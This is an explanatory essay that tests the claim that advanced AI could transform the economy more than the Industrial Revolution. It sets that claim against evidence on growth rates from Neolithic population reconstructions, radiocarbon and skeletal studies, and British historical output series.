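# Advanced AI compared with the Neolithic and industrial revolutions: the evidence on economic growth rates

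## What is being compared when AI is set beside the two revolutions?

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement on artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy. They wrote that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could then cause an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI systems.

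Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a forecast, because the words "may" and "could" are compatible with very different expectations. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, also signed, although *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity. The signatories did not specify what would have to be larger than in the Industrial Revolution.

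The Neolithic Revolution was the shift of many human groups from hunting and gathering to farming and settled life. It began separately in several parts of the world after the last Ice Age ended, about 11,700 years ago, and made much larger populations possible. The Industrial Revolution was the move to mechanised manufacturing, increasingly using coal and steam, which started in eighteenth-century Britain. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, dates the Industrial Revolution from the 1760s to the 1830s. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) extends it to the middle of the nineteenth century and also uses the name for the long era of growth that followed.

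### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Total output is population multiplied by output per head. Its usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the world. GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The growth rate of total output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per head, so if population grows by 1% a year and output per head by 2%, total output grows by about 3%.

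Writers on AI and growth cause a good deal of confusion by moving between total output and output per head. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, works mainly with gross world product (GWP), because the long historical series shows its acceleration most strongly. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, uses British output per head. Any difference between their growth figures therefore partly reflects population growth.

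Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last. The effect is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the yearly growth rate as a fraction. Dividing 70 by the rate in percent gives a close estimate at low rates but is less accurate at high ones. At 30% growth, it gives 2.3 years, while the exact figure is 2.6.

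The last column of the table pairs each rate with a figure of roughly that size. The historical figures come from Davidson and Clancy. The AI figures come from *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), in which the economists Moll and Imas answer "probably not".

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years (start = 1) | A figure of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1,730 years | 1.01 | World output around 5000 BCE (0.03%) |
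| 0.1% | 690 years | 1.03 | British output per head, 1252–1652 (0.07%) |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.3 | British output per head, 1850–1913 (1.02%) |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 | Output per head in the richest countries since 1900 |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 | Top of Moll and Imas's "reasonable baseline" for the next 10–15 years (4–5%) |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 | Top of the range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested for AI |
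| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 | Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth" of GWP |

Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the yearly growth rate. Someone who answers "twice as rich", which sounds like a lot, has predicted growth of 4.7% a year. Ten times as rich means 16.6% a year, and if that rate held for 30 years, people would be a hundred times as rich. This method is useful because 5% and 15% a year can look similar, even though they lead to very different incomes.

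### A higher level or a faster rate

New technology can lift output once, or it can make output grow faster from then on. Economists call the one-off gain a level effect. A lasting change in the average growth rate is a growth break.

An economy that produces 100 units and grows by 2% a year will produce 122 after ten years. If AI makes the whole economy 10% more productive, with the gain spread evenly over those ten years, and growth then falls back to 2%, output after ten years will be 134. If AI instead raises growth to 3% permanently, output after ten years will also be 134. Throughout the decade the two economies are almost indistinguishable, because both grow by about 3% a year.

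After fifty years, the economy with the one-off gain produces 296 and the economy with the faster growth rate produces 438. After a hundred years, they produce 797 and 1,922, compared with 724 without AI.

A level effect can still be large. If AI eventually made the economy ten times as productive and the gain took thirty years to arrive, annual growth would average about eight percentage points above normal over that period before subsiding. To people living through it, the distinction between a level effect and a permanent rise in the growth rate would matter little.

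### Splitting growth into its sources

Output can rise because people work more hours, have more machines, or get more out of the same hours and machines. Growth accounting separates these causes. It weights the growth of capital and of labour by each one's share of total costs and subtracts the sum from the growth of output. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

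The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) supplies a worked case for American private business outside farming. In 2025 capital input grew by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. Those figures imply a weight of a little under 0.4 on capital, and so:

output growth 2.6% − combined input growth 1.7% ≈ TFP growth 0.8%

(The subtraction gives 0.9; the Bureau rounds each figure separately.) So about two-thirds of that year's growth came from more capital and labour.

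TFP is only a loose measure of technology. It is the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not explain, and the Bureau's *Technical notes* lists its sources as technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses, and "other factors". Technology can also raise growth without at first raising TFP. If a firm fills a building with new computers and its output rises only by what that much extra capital would normally yield, TFP does not change. Anyone looking for AI's effect in the growth figures therefore has to look at investment as well as TFP.

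### The Malthusian economy

Before industrialization, growth accounting of this kind would have missed most of the effect of better technology, which was mainly to increase the population. In a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, technological improvements lead to a larger population rather than lasting gains in income per head.

Most empirical work on such economies uses four equations, which appear in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870. Leaving out random shocks, and with wages and population in logarithms, they are:

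- wage = α − β × population
- birth rate = c₁ + γ × wage
- death rate = c₂ − δ × wage
- population this year = population last year + births − deaths

Here α is the level of technology. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and β measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. The coefficients γ and δ measure how much births rise and deaths fall, respectively, when wages go up.

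When farmers find a better way to plough, technology (α) rises, and at first wages rise too. Families have more children and fewer people die, so the population grows. With more people on the same land, wages fall until births equal deaths again, at a wage of (c₂ − c₁)/(γ + δ). Technology does not appear in that expression, so better ploughing leaves the long-run wage unchanged.

Population, however, has risen permanently, by the improvement in α divided by β. If β is 0.5, a technique that would raise wages by about 10% at a given population eventually supports about 22% more people. Total output is larger, with no lasting gain in output per head.

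If technology improves steadily, population is always catching up, and wages settle somewhat above their old equilibrium but still do not grow.

Flat incomes are therefore poor evidence that a society is stagnant. DeLong's *The False Calm Before Steam* quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who argues that the lack of growth in income per head before industry reflects Malthusian population dynamics, and that human capabilities were growing throughout. Progress in such an economy shows up in the number of people, so a search for the effect of farming has to begin with population counts.

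### What "as big as the Industrial Revolution" can mean

The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Korinek whether AI would be as big as the Industrial Revolution, and he answered that it would be in many ways, and bigger in some. People who make the comparison may mean the change in the growth rate, the total gain in living standards, or the speed of the change, and an event can be enormous by one of these measures and ordinary by another.

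In Clancy's figures for Britain, the growth rate rises from 0.07% a year before the Industrial Revolution to 1.02% after it, an increase of about fifteen times, or just under one percentage point. Output per head in the richest countries now grows by about 2% a year. Multiplying that rate by fifteen gives 30%, while adding one percentage point gives only 3%.

Clancy prefers to compare the rise with how much growth already varied from year to year. In Britain at the outset of the Industrial Revolution, years with growth ten times the long-run average were fairly common, because the average was so close to zero. Such years are much rarer today. By his measure, an acceleration like Britain's would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8%. So even people who are all discussing growth rates and accept the same historical data can mean anything from 3% to 30% growth by a comparable acceleration.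 The ratio is the most dramatic of these measures and probably the most fragile, because it divides by a medieval growth rate very near zero.

The comparison may be of **the total gain in living standards**, however long it takes. If income per head keeps growing at its present rate of 2% a year, it will rise tenfold in about 116 years, so a vast improvement requires no break in the growth rate.

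The Neolithic Revolution fits this meaning badly because it may not have raised living standards. If early farming societies were Malthusian, farming greatly increased population and total output but left the typical person's income about where it had been. The Industrial Revolution fits better, though two generations of workers lived through it before its gains reached their pay. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that British output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

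The July statement mentions both the size and the speed of the change, and Korinek's own comment that day was about speed. He said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give only a few years. Kishtainy reports a finding by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that steam power, in use since the late eighteenth century, brought its productivity gains only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Information technology took less time than steam to raise productivity.

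A rapid change can be modest in size. If the 10% gain in the example above arrived in two years instead of ten, it would still be much smaller than the Industrial Revolution, but it would be far harder on the people whose jobs it changed. Much of the worry about AI and employment is about speed and does not depend on forecasts of growth in 2050.

### Transformative AI

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, built the comparison into its definition of "transformative AI", the term it adopted for the systems its grants were meant to prepare for. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a change in society "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose this yardstick because both revolutions changed civilisation permanently and seem to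 have come largely from new technologies and ideas. Since two such changes had happened in about 10,000 years, he thought it a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

Karnofsky saw that this left a lot to judgement and added a more detailed version. AI would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

- it could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that went on to drive such a transition;
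- it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
- it was itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Only the condition about jobs can be checked without first deciding how big the Industrial Revolution was. That condition concerns what AI can do, not what happens to output once firms can buy it. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither version of his definition strictly implies the other.

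*What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* reports that most readers took the short definition of transformative AI to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which is a much smaller change. To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. His charts compare total gains, and he left out farming because most of its spread came before written records.

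Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collect four definitions of "transformative AI" and object that it remains unclear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. They distinguish AI that resembles electricity, a technology with many uses across the economy, from AI that changes the basis of production as farming and industry did. They also point to nuclear weapons, which transformed war and diplomacy but had little broad effect on the economy.

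Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used a growth rate instead of the historical comparison. Her draft report, as Davidson describes it, defines transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. This definition has the advantage that statisticians could check it, but it excludes a great deal. AI that permanently raised world growth from 3% to 6% would fall far short of Cotra's threshold, yet after a century the world would produce about 340 times as much as at the start, compared with 19 times at 3% growth.

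## Did farming make the human economy grow faster?

Nobody recorded the world's output while farming was spreading, so every growth rate for that era is a modern reconstruction. Economists estimate output by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per head. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, built such a series going back a million years and documented the source of each number.

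### Two guesses multiplied

For population between 10,000 BCE and 1900, Roodman used figures that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For earlier dates he used those of Edward Deevey, who in 1960 put the human population at 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Such totals come from multiplying an area by a population density. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey multiplied 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land by 0.012 people per square kilometre. Roodman found that a rival estimate from 1984 gave a total of half a million people, although its stated area and density multiply to 9.65 million.

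Estimates of income per head rest on even less observation. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for the years 1 and 1000 and for several dates from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year. With a population of four million, that gives a gross world product of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. To fill the gaps between Maddison's early dates, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell in step with population. He acknowledged that this rule fails around the Black Death. Average income in Europe probably rose after the plague, but in his series world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell.

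In a series published in 1998, DeLong observed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and he projected that relationship back a million years. Roodman objected that the relationship came from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions and so might not hold for periods when those conditions prevailed. Maddison estimates that income per head fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method gives $404, $494 and $512 for the same years. The two series disagree about whether income rose or fell over the first thousand years, but both keep it between about $400 and $570, so in both, changes in total output come mainly from the population figures.

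The population figures are poor. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six datasets and concluded that very few, if any, are independent. Later compilers took numbers from McEvedy and Jones, who had relied on work decades older. McEvedy and Jones joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky", and they based their total for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of present-day gorillas. Published world totals seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the compilers copied one another.

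Roodman took his margins of error from HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use. Its compilers put the uncertainty in world population at about ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. The top of the range is therefore seven times the bottom for 1 CE, and the range for 10,000 BCE runs from zero to twice the central estimate. The compilers did not say how likely the true figure is to lie inside these ranges. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about income. In his statistical work, Roodman gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

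Errors of this size have little effect on an average over a very long period. If population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 1 billion in 1800, it grew by 0.047% a year. With a starting population of 8 million, the rate would be 0.041%, and with 2 million it would be 0.053%. Population therefore grew by roughly 0.04% or 0.05% a year between the end of the Ice Age and industrialisation.

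A *change* in the growth rate is much harder to establish, because it depends on the figures from both before and after the change. Going from Deevey's 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE to 4 million in 10,000 BCE takes growth of only 0.001% a year, so in Roodman's series growth becomes about forty times faster once farming begins. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) explained why the rate before farming tells us little. The early totals are the inhabited area of the world multiplied by the population density of modern foragers, so they can grow only when people settle new land. Calculating them this way means assuming that foragers never lived more densely as their techniques improved, and the sharp bend at 10,000 BCE is partly a product of that assumption. The assumption also affects the curves that economists fit to the series.

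Newberry's summary of HYDE has the same weakness, because he counted everyone who lived between 10,000 BCE and 1750 CE as a farmer. It gives typical population growth of about 0% a year for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% for farmers and 1% since industrialisation.

### How dates and skeletons stand in for people

Archaeologists can measure change within a region without guessing a world total. Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal from a hearth or a bone from a rubbish pit. More people leave more hearths and more rubbish. The number of dated samples from each century can therefore stand in for the size of the population, in relative terms. Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović (2016), in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

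1. Collect the published radiocarbon dates for a region and discard those with large laboratory errors.
2. Group the dates that come from the same phase of the same site, so that a heavily studied village does not count many times over.
3. Convert each radiocarbon age into calendar years. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so each sample yields a spread of possible years with a probability for each.
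4. Add up the spreads. The result is a summed probability distribution, a curve that should rise and fall with population.
5. Allow for decay and erosion, which have destroyed more of the older material.
6. Simulate thousands of curves for a population of constant size, and treat only departures from their range as real.

The method can still mislead. Crema and Shoda (2021), in *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, warn that converting radiocarbon dates to calendar years can by itself produce peaks at the same date on different continents. Archaeologists' choices about what to date can also distort the results. Porčić and colleagues found a peak in Serbia around 6000 BCE and suspected that it might come from researchers being eager to date the earliest farming sites. A farming village also counts the same as a forager camp unless researchers correct for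 its size.

Cemeteries provide a different kind of evidence about population growth. The usual measure is the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 as a share of all those aged 5 or more. Researchers leave out younger children because burials under-represent them. In a growing population, each generation is larger than the one before, so young people make up a larger share of both the living and the dead. A high share of young skeletons is therefore a sign of high birth rates, though it can look like a sign of high child mortality.

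The measure gives little information about how many people died overall. Newberry notes that more births do not guarantee a larger population, since deaths may rise too.

### The baby boom and what followed

The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found that the share of young skeletons jumps when farming begins. In *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions* (2011), he reported an abrupt rise in fertility in data from 200 cemeteries and named the change the Neolithic demographic transition. *When the world's population took off* (2011) puts the increase at two births per woman. Naji (2005) found the same pattern in 62 North American cemeteries.

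Downey, Bocaege and colleagues tested the pattern on 101 European cemeteries in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014). Farming took some 4,000 years to cross the continent, so they dated each cemetery relative to when farming arrived in its region. The median share of young skeletons was 0.16 among the foragers and 0.27 among the farmers.

Bocquet-Appel attributes farmers' higher birth rate to mothers having more energy. Foraging women moved often and ate fewer calories, and breastfeeding under that strain delays the next pregnancy. Settled women who ate cereals recovered sooner, so they had children closer together.

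In his theory, population first grows by 1% to 2% a year. Then mortality rises to match births and growth stops, because people living close together in one place contaminate their surroundings, catch new diseases, wean their infants earlier and eat a narrower diet.

Population growth of around 1% a year could not have lasted through the farming era. At that rate, a population multiplies about 21,000 times in 1,000 years, so a village of 100 people would become a nation of 2 million. Populations can grow this fast for a few generations or a few centuries while farmers are filling up a region.

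Radiocarbon dates confirm that populations boomed after farming arrived and that the booms ended, but they give lower growth rates. Using 8,023 dates from 24 European regions, Downey and colleagues found that population grew 0.17% a year for 420 years after farming arrived, then fell by about 20% over the next 840 years. In Serbia, Porčić and colleagues found that population rose after 6200 BCE, when farming arrived, and fell steeply some 700 or 800 years later. Around Italy, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues traced a boom that began 8,100 years ago, peaked 7,500 years ago and gave way to a thousand years of decline (*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, 2023).

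Crema and Shoda studied a case outside Europe, the arrival of wet-rice farming on the Japanese island of Kyushu, using 288 dates. They estimated that growth rose from about −0.02% a year to between 0.23% and 0.29% around 700 BCE. Their sample was small, and a model with a constant growth rate fitted only slightly worse.

Downey and colleagues' figures for Europe give an average growth rate of about 0.04% a year over the 1,260 years from the arrival of farming to the bottom of the decline. The exact match with the next result is partly luck, because the average depends on the end date, but the agreement in order of magnitude is not luck.

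### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct the population of Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, when people there did not farm. It grew by 0.041% (±0.003) a year, which doubles a population about every 1,700 years. They compared this with published rates for other places, including Europe while its people were farming or taking it up, and found no difference beyond the margins of error. They concluded that the arrival of farming had not accelerated long-term growth, and that the global climate or something in human biology must have set the rate everywhere.

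They also calculated that, with the death rates of modern foragers, women must have 4.11 children on average for the population to grow by 0.04% a year, and 4.15 for it to grow by 0.08%. By the same arithmetic, two extra births per woman with no change in mortality would produce growth of roughly 1.5% a year, which is in the middle of Bocquet-Appel's first stage. So if he is right about births, deaths must have risen soon afterward and by nearly as much, or the summed dates would show a population explosion lasting millennia.

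Zahid and colleagues cross-checked their results against a growth rate from the HYDE population estimates, but this check is weaker than they took it to be. The estimates are completely independent of the radiocarbon method, as the paper says, but they are the educated guesses that Newberry traced back to McEvedy and Jones. The control group, Wyoming and Colorado, is also a problem because its curve levels off and then falls between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago. Zahid and colleagues pointed out that the curve for the whole of North America does not, but some North Americans had begun to farm by then, so the continent is no longer a comparison group without farming.

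### Why the rates differ a hundredfold

Anthropologists who count living foragers find much faster population growth. The Aché of Paraguay grew by 2% a year between 1930 and 1970, and the Hadza of Tanzania have grown by 1.6% a year. At such rates, a hundred people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, which has never happened. Anthropologists call this mismatch the forager population paradox.

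Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, asked whether modern medicine or the end of local warfare could explain the high population growth rates of recent hunter-gatherers. They turned to tax records of the Sámi, who were hunting and gathering in northern Norway and Finland in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Those communities also grew by 1% to 3% a year in good times, but then crashed. War between Sweden and Russia destroyed some of them around 1580, and a collapse between 1645 and 1655 followed rapid growth, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game.

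Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested the radiocarbon method on a simulated forager population that rises and falls every 50 to 100 years around a level set by the local food supply, which they raised in steps. They drew 5,000 calendar dates from the simulation, gave each a realistic laboratory error, and built a radiocarbon curve as an archaeologist would. The curve almost entirely missed the booms and crashes, but it tracked the long-term average. It grew by 0.1% a year, close to the food supply's growth rate of 0.07%.

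They conclude that the two kinds of rate measure different things. A census of living people measures births, deaths and migration, while a radiocarbon curve spanning thousands of years measures gradual change in the region's carrying capacity, the population it can feed in the long run.

The table compares the rates that Tallavaara and Jørgensen collected for foragers with rates for farmers from Downey and colleagues and from Crema and Shoda.

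| Population | Time covered | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché foragers | 40 years | 2% | 35 years |
| Agta foragers, Philippines | 15 years | 1.4% | 50 years |
| Sámi communities, growth spells only | decades | 1–3% | 23–70 years |
| Foragers in Wyoming's Big Horn Basin, growth spells only | centuries | 0.16–0.31% | 220–430 years |
| Rice farmers, Kyushu | about 800 years | 0.23–0.29% | 240–300 years |
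| First European farmers, boom only | 420 years | 0.17% | 400 years |
| First European farmers, boom and decline | 1,260 years | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| Australia | 5,000 years | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | 7,000 years | 0.04% | 1,700 years |

The length of the period measured explains the differences in growth rates much better than how people got their food. Over centuries, foragers and farmers both grew by two or three tenths of a percent a year, and over millennia both grew by a few hundredths. Comparing a farming boom with the seven-thousand-year average for foragers would misleadingly suggest that farming sped up growth enormously.

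This undermines Zahid and colleagues' calculation of 4.11 births, which Tallavaara and Jørgensen single out as the kind of inference that fails when a growth rate does not come from births and deaths. It also removes the need to explain how births and deaths could stay so finely balanced for thousands of years, because populations grew fast, overshot and crashed, and only the average rose slowly. The equal pace of farmers and foragers does not require a common biological regulator either. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that foragers can grow in the long run only if their environment becomes more productive, whereas farmers can also raise the yield of their land themselves. In Wyoming and Colorado, some of the early growth may also have come from people filling empty land, since they had reached the Americas only a few thousand years before the curve begins.

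The comparison of trends still holds. Over several thousand years, the average population of early farming Europe did not grow faster than that of foraging North America by any margin the dates can detect.

### A faster rate or a higher ceiling

Farming clearly raised the ceiling on population. From ethnographic records and the size of excavated settlements, Downey and colleagues estimated that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a forager one. Newberry puts typical density at 0.1 people per square kilometre for hunter-gatherers and 0.6 for farmers, though he regards the forager figure as highly uncertain. The booms in the radiocarbon record look like populations climbing from the old ceiling to the new one and overshooting it, which is a rise in the level of population without a lasting increase in its growth rate.

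Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, called the path of population growth perhaps the most telling measure of evolutionary success. Foragers did as well as farmers by that measure, yet farmers took over most of the habitable world. They did not need a faster long-run growth rate to do so, because where the two groups met, farmers could support several people on land that had fed one forager, and their population grew quickly for a few centuries after they arrived.

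Whether farming also raised the long-run rate is harder to settle, but average population growth during the Ice Age and before was almost certainly far below 0.04% a year. At that rate, counting back from 1 billion people in 1800 leaves only a handful alive 50,000 years ago. Zahid and colleagues made this calculation themselves and thought it compatible with a very small early population that later shrank in the depths of the Ice Age. But if a population stays small for tens of thousands of years and then grows by 0.04% a year for twelve thousand, its growth has sped up. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* quotes a conventional estimate of 0.001% to 0.003% a year for the Ice Age and before, though the exact figure is a guess. Kelly, a co-author of the Wyoming study, therefore went too far in suggesting to Wyoming Public Media (2016) that the only big change in human population history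 may have come in the nineteenth century.

The change in growth is hard to date. It came somewhere around the end of the Ice Age, when the climate became warmer, wetter and steadier for everyone, including the foragers of Wyoming. Dow and Reed report that in south-west Asia population density rose with the warming that followed the coldest phase of the Ice Age, before anyone there farmed. In eastern North America, Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding found that population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago, while people domesticated plants only about 5,000 years ago, as reported in *Archaeology*'s *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016). Farming there looks more like a response to crowding than its cause. Genetic evidence does not settle the order of events either. Parkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that population growth became five times faster with farming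 in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, while Zahid and colleagues cite analyses in which the worldwide expansion began earlier.

The strongest argument that farming changed the growth rate rests on what happened later. The population grew from 4 million to 1 billion over twelve thousand years, a 250-fold increase, which a single sixfold rise in the ceiling on population cannot explain. The ceiling had to keep rising. Farmers could keep raising it through better crops, animals and tools, whereas foragers, who depend on what nature provides, could not do so indefinitely. In northern China, according to *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, the number of settlements grew almost exponentially through the Neolithic, with notable upturns between 5000 and 4000 BCE and again from 3000 BCE. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* places the point at which farming's explosive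 potential becomes detectable in the middle of the Holocene, the warm period since the last Ice Age, thousands of years after the first harvests.

The most likely account is that farming raised the ceiling on population within a few centuries wherever it arrived, and later sustained a growth rate that a milder climate had first made possible. The precise date of 10,000 BCE for this break in growth comes from the way Deevey and his successors made their estimates. A rise from 0.002% to 0.04% a year is a twentyfold acceleration, but it adds only about 0.04 percentage points to annual growth.

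### Why people did not become richer

In the long-run series, income per head rises only from Roodman's $400 in 10,000 BCE to Maddison's $467 in 1 CE, a gain of one-sixth in ten thousand years. The $400 is an assumption, so the series is not evidence that living standards stood still, and any such evidence has to come from human remains.

Parkinson and colleagues compiled measurements of several hundred skeletons from the central Mediterranean, spanning 30,000 years. Average height and body mass were lowest about 6,500 years ago, well into the farming era, and recovered over the following millennia. But the decline began long before farming reached Italy, so farming did not start it, though it may have made it worse. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, describe a wider consensus among archaeologists that health deteriorated as populations grew.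 There were exceptions in many regions, but almost nothing in the skeletons suggests that the first farmers lived better than the foragers before them.

In a Malthusian economy, better technology increases the population. Farming also affected births and deaths directly. Settled women had more children at any given income, which lowers the income at which births and deaths balance. Disease also killed more people at any given income, which raises it. In theory, the net effect on that income could go either way.

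Wells and Stock explain the small skeletons by how the body divides a limited supply of energy among growth, upkeep, reproduction and defence against infection. They argue that farming increased the total supply, but that crowded and infected villages favoured people whose bodies used more of it for immunity and bearing children, which left less for growth. If so, small skeletons are a poor guide to how much food people produced.

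## How much, and how suddenly, did the Industrial Revolution raise growth?

For the farming era, every growth rate rests on guesses about world population or on counts of radiocarbon dates. England is better documented from the thirteenth century on, because landlords, churches and tax collectors kept written accounts that historians have used to estimate output per head year by year. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, added up the output of farms, workshops and services and found that English income per head grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, started from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, and put growth at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% from 1700 to 1870. At 0.48% a year, income takes about 145 years to double, so average growth over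 the period that contains the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards, though a 170-year average doesn't show how growth changed within the period.

### Two accelerations in output per head

The quality of the series depends on what people wrote down at the time. For agriculture, Broadberry and his co-authors multiplied acreage by yield per acre, using manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of dead farmers' goods from 1553 to 1720, and farm accounts after that. No comparable source covers the years between 1492 and 1553, so they inferred farm output for that period from prices and wages. For industry they used export records for woollen cloth, a reconstruction of which blast furnaces were working, and counts of book titles. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population.

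Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, took this series as given, extended it to 1913 and looked for lasting changes in its trend. They treated the Black Death, which reached England in 1348, as having raised output per head by 36% in a single jump, with the same near-zero growth before and after.

| Period | Growth of output per head, per year | 95% confidence interval |
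|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

Growth rose after the English Civil War, fell back to a modest rate for more than a century, and then rose again after the Napoleonic Wars. Clancy rescales this last increase, of roughly one percentage point, to today's economies.

The confidence intervals look narrow, but they treat the break dates as known. Crafts and Mills chose those dates by eye, guided by Broadberry's narrative. They mention an earlier test by other economists that allowed exactly two breaks between 1270 and 2011 and put them at 1582 and 1853. When Crafts and Mills instead fitted a smooth trend, which needs no break dates, the margins of error were so wide that growth never differed significantly between periods. The series is good evidence that growth rose in more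 than one step, but it dates those steps poorly.

Growth in total output rose more sharply than growth in output per head, from 0.60% a year between 1477 and 1781 to 2.04% a year between 1782 and 1913. Population growth accounted for roughly half of the later rate. Broadberry thinks what was really new was that population and output per head grew together. Output per head had grown slightly faster in the decades after the Black Death, and again in the late seventeenth century, than it did in the first half of the nineteenth, but the population was falling in both earlier periods. He also stresses that Britain had fewer and milder years of shrinking output than its rivals, so each spell of growth started from a higher level.

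### Separating productivity from plague

Output per head can rise without any improvement in technique. After the Black Death killed about a third of the English, the survivors had more land each and no longer needed to farm the worst of it. Real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, then fell as the population recovered. If we measured technical progress by wages, we would conclude that technique had improved greatly by the fifteenth century and that most of the improvement had been lost by 1600.

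Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, devised a way to remove this distortion. They estimate that English TFP growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade (about 0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade (about 0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860.

In the wage equation of the Malthusian model, better technique raises wages and a larger population lowers them. Economists call this equation a labour demand curve, because it relates the number of workers to the wage that employers will pay each of them. They can work out productivity from wages and population if they know β, the steepness of the curve. But better technique also increases the population, so a simple comparison of wages with population would mix the effect of population on wages with the effect of technique.

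The plague makes it possible to estimate how the number of workers affects wages, because it changed that number for reasons unrelated to production techniques. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers, passed in 1351, capped wages at their pre-plague level. The comparison gives β = 0.70, so losing a third of the workforce raises wages by about a third.

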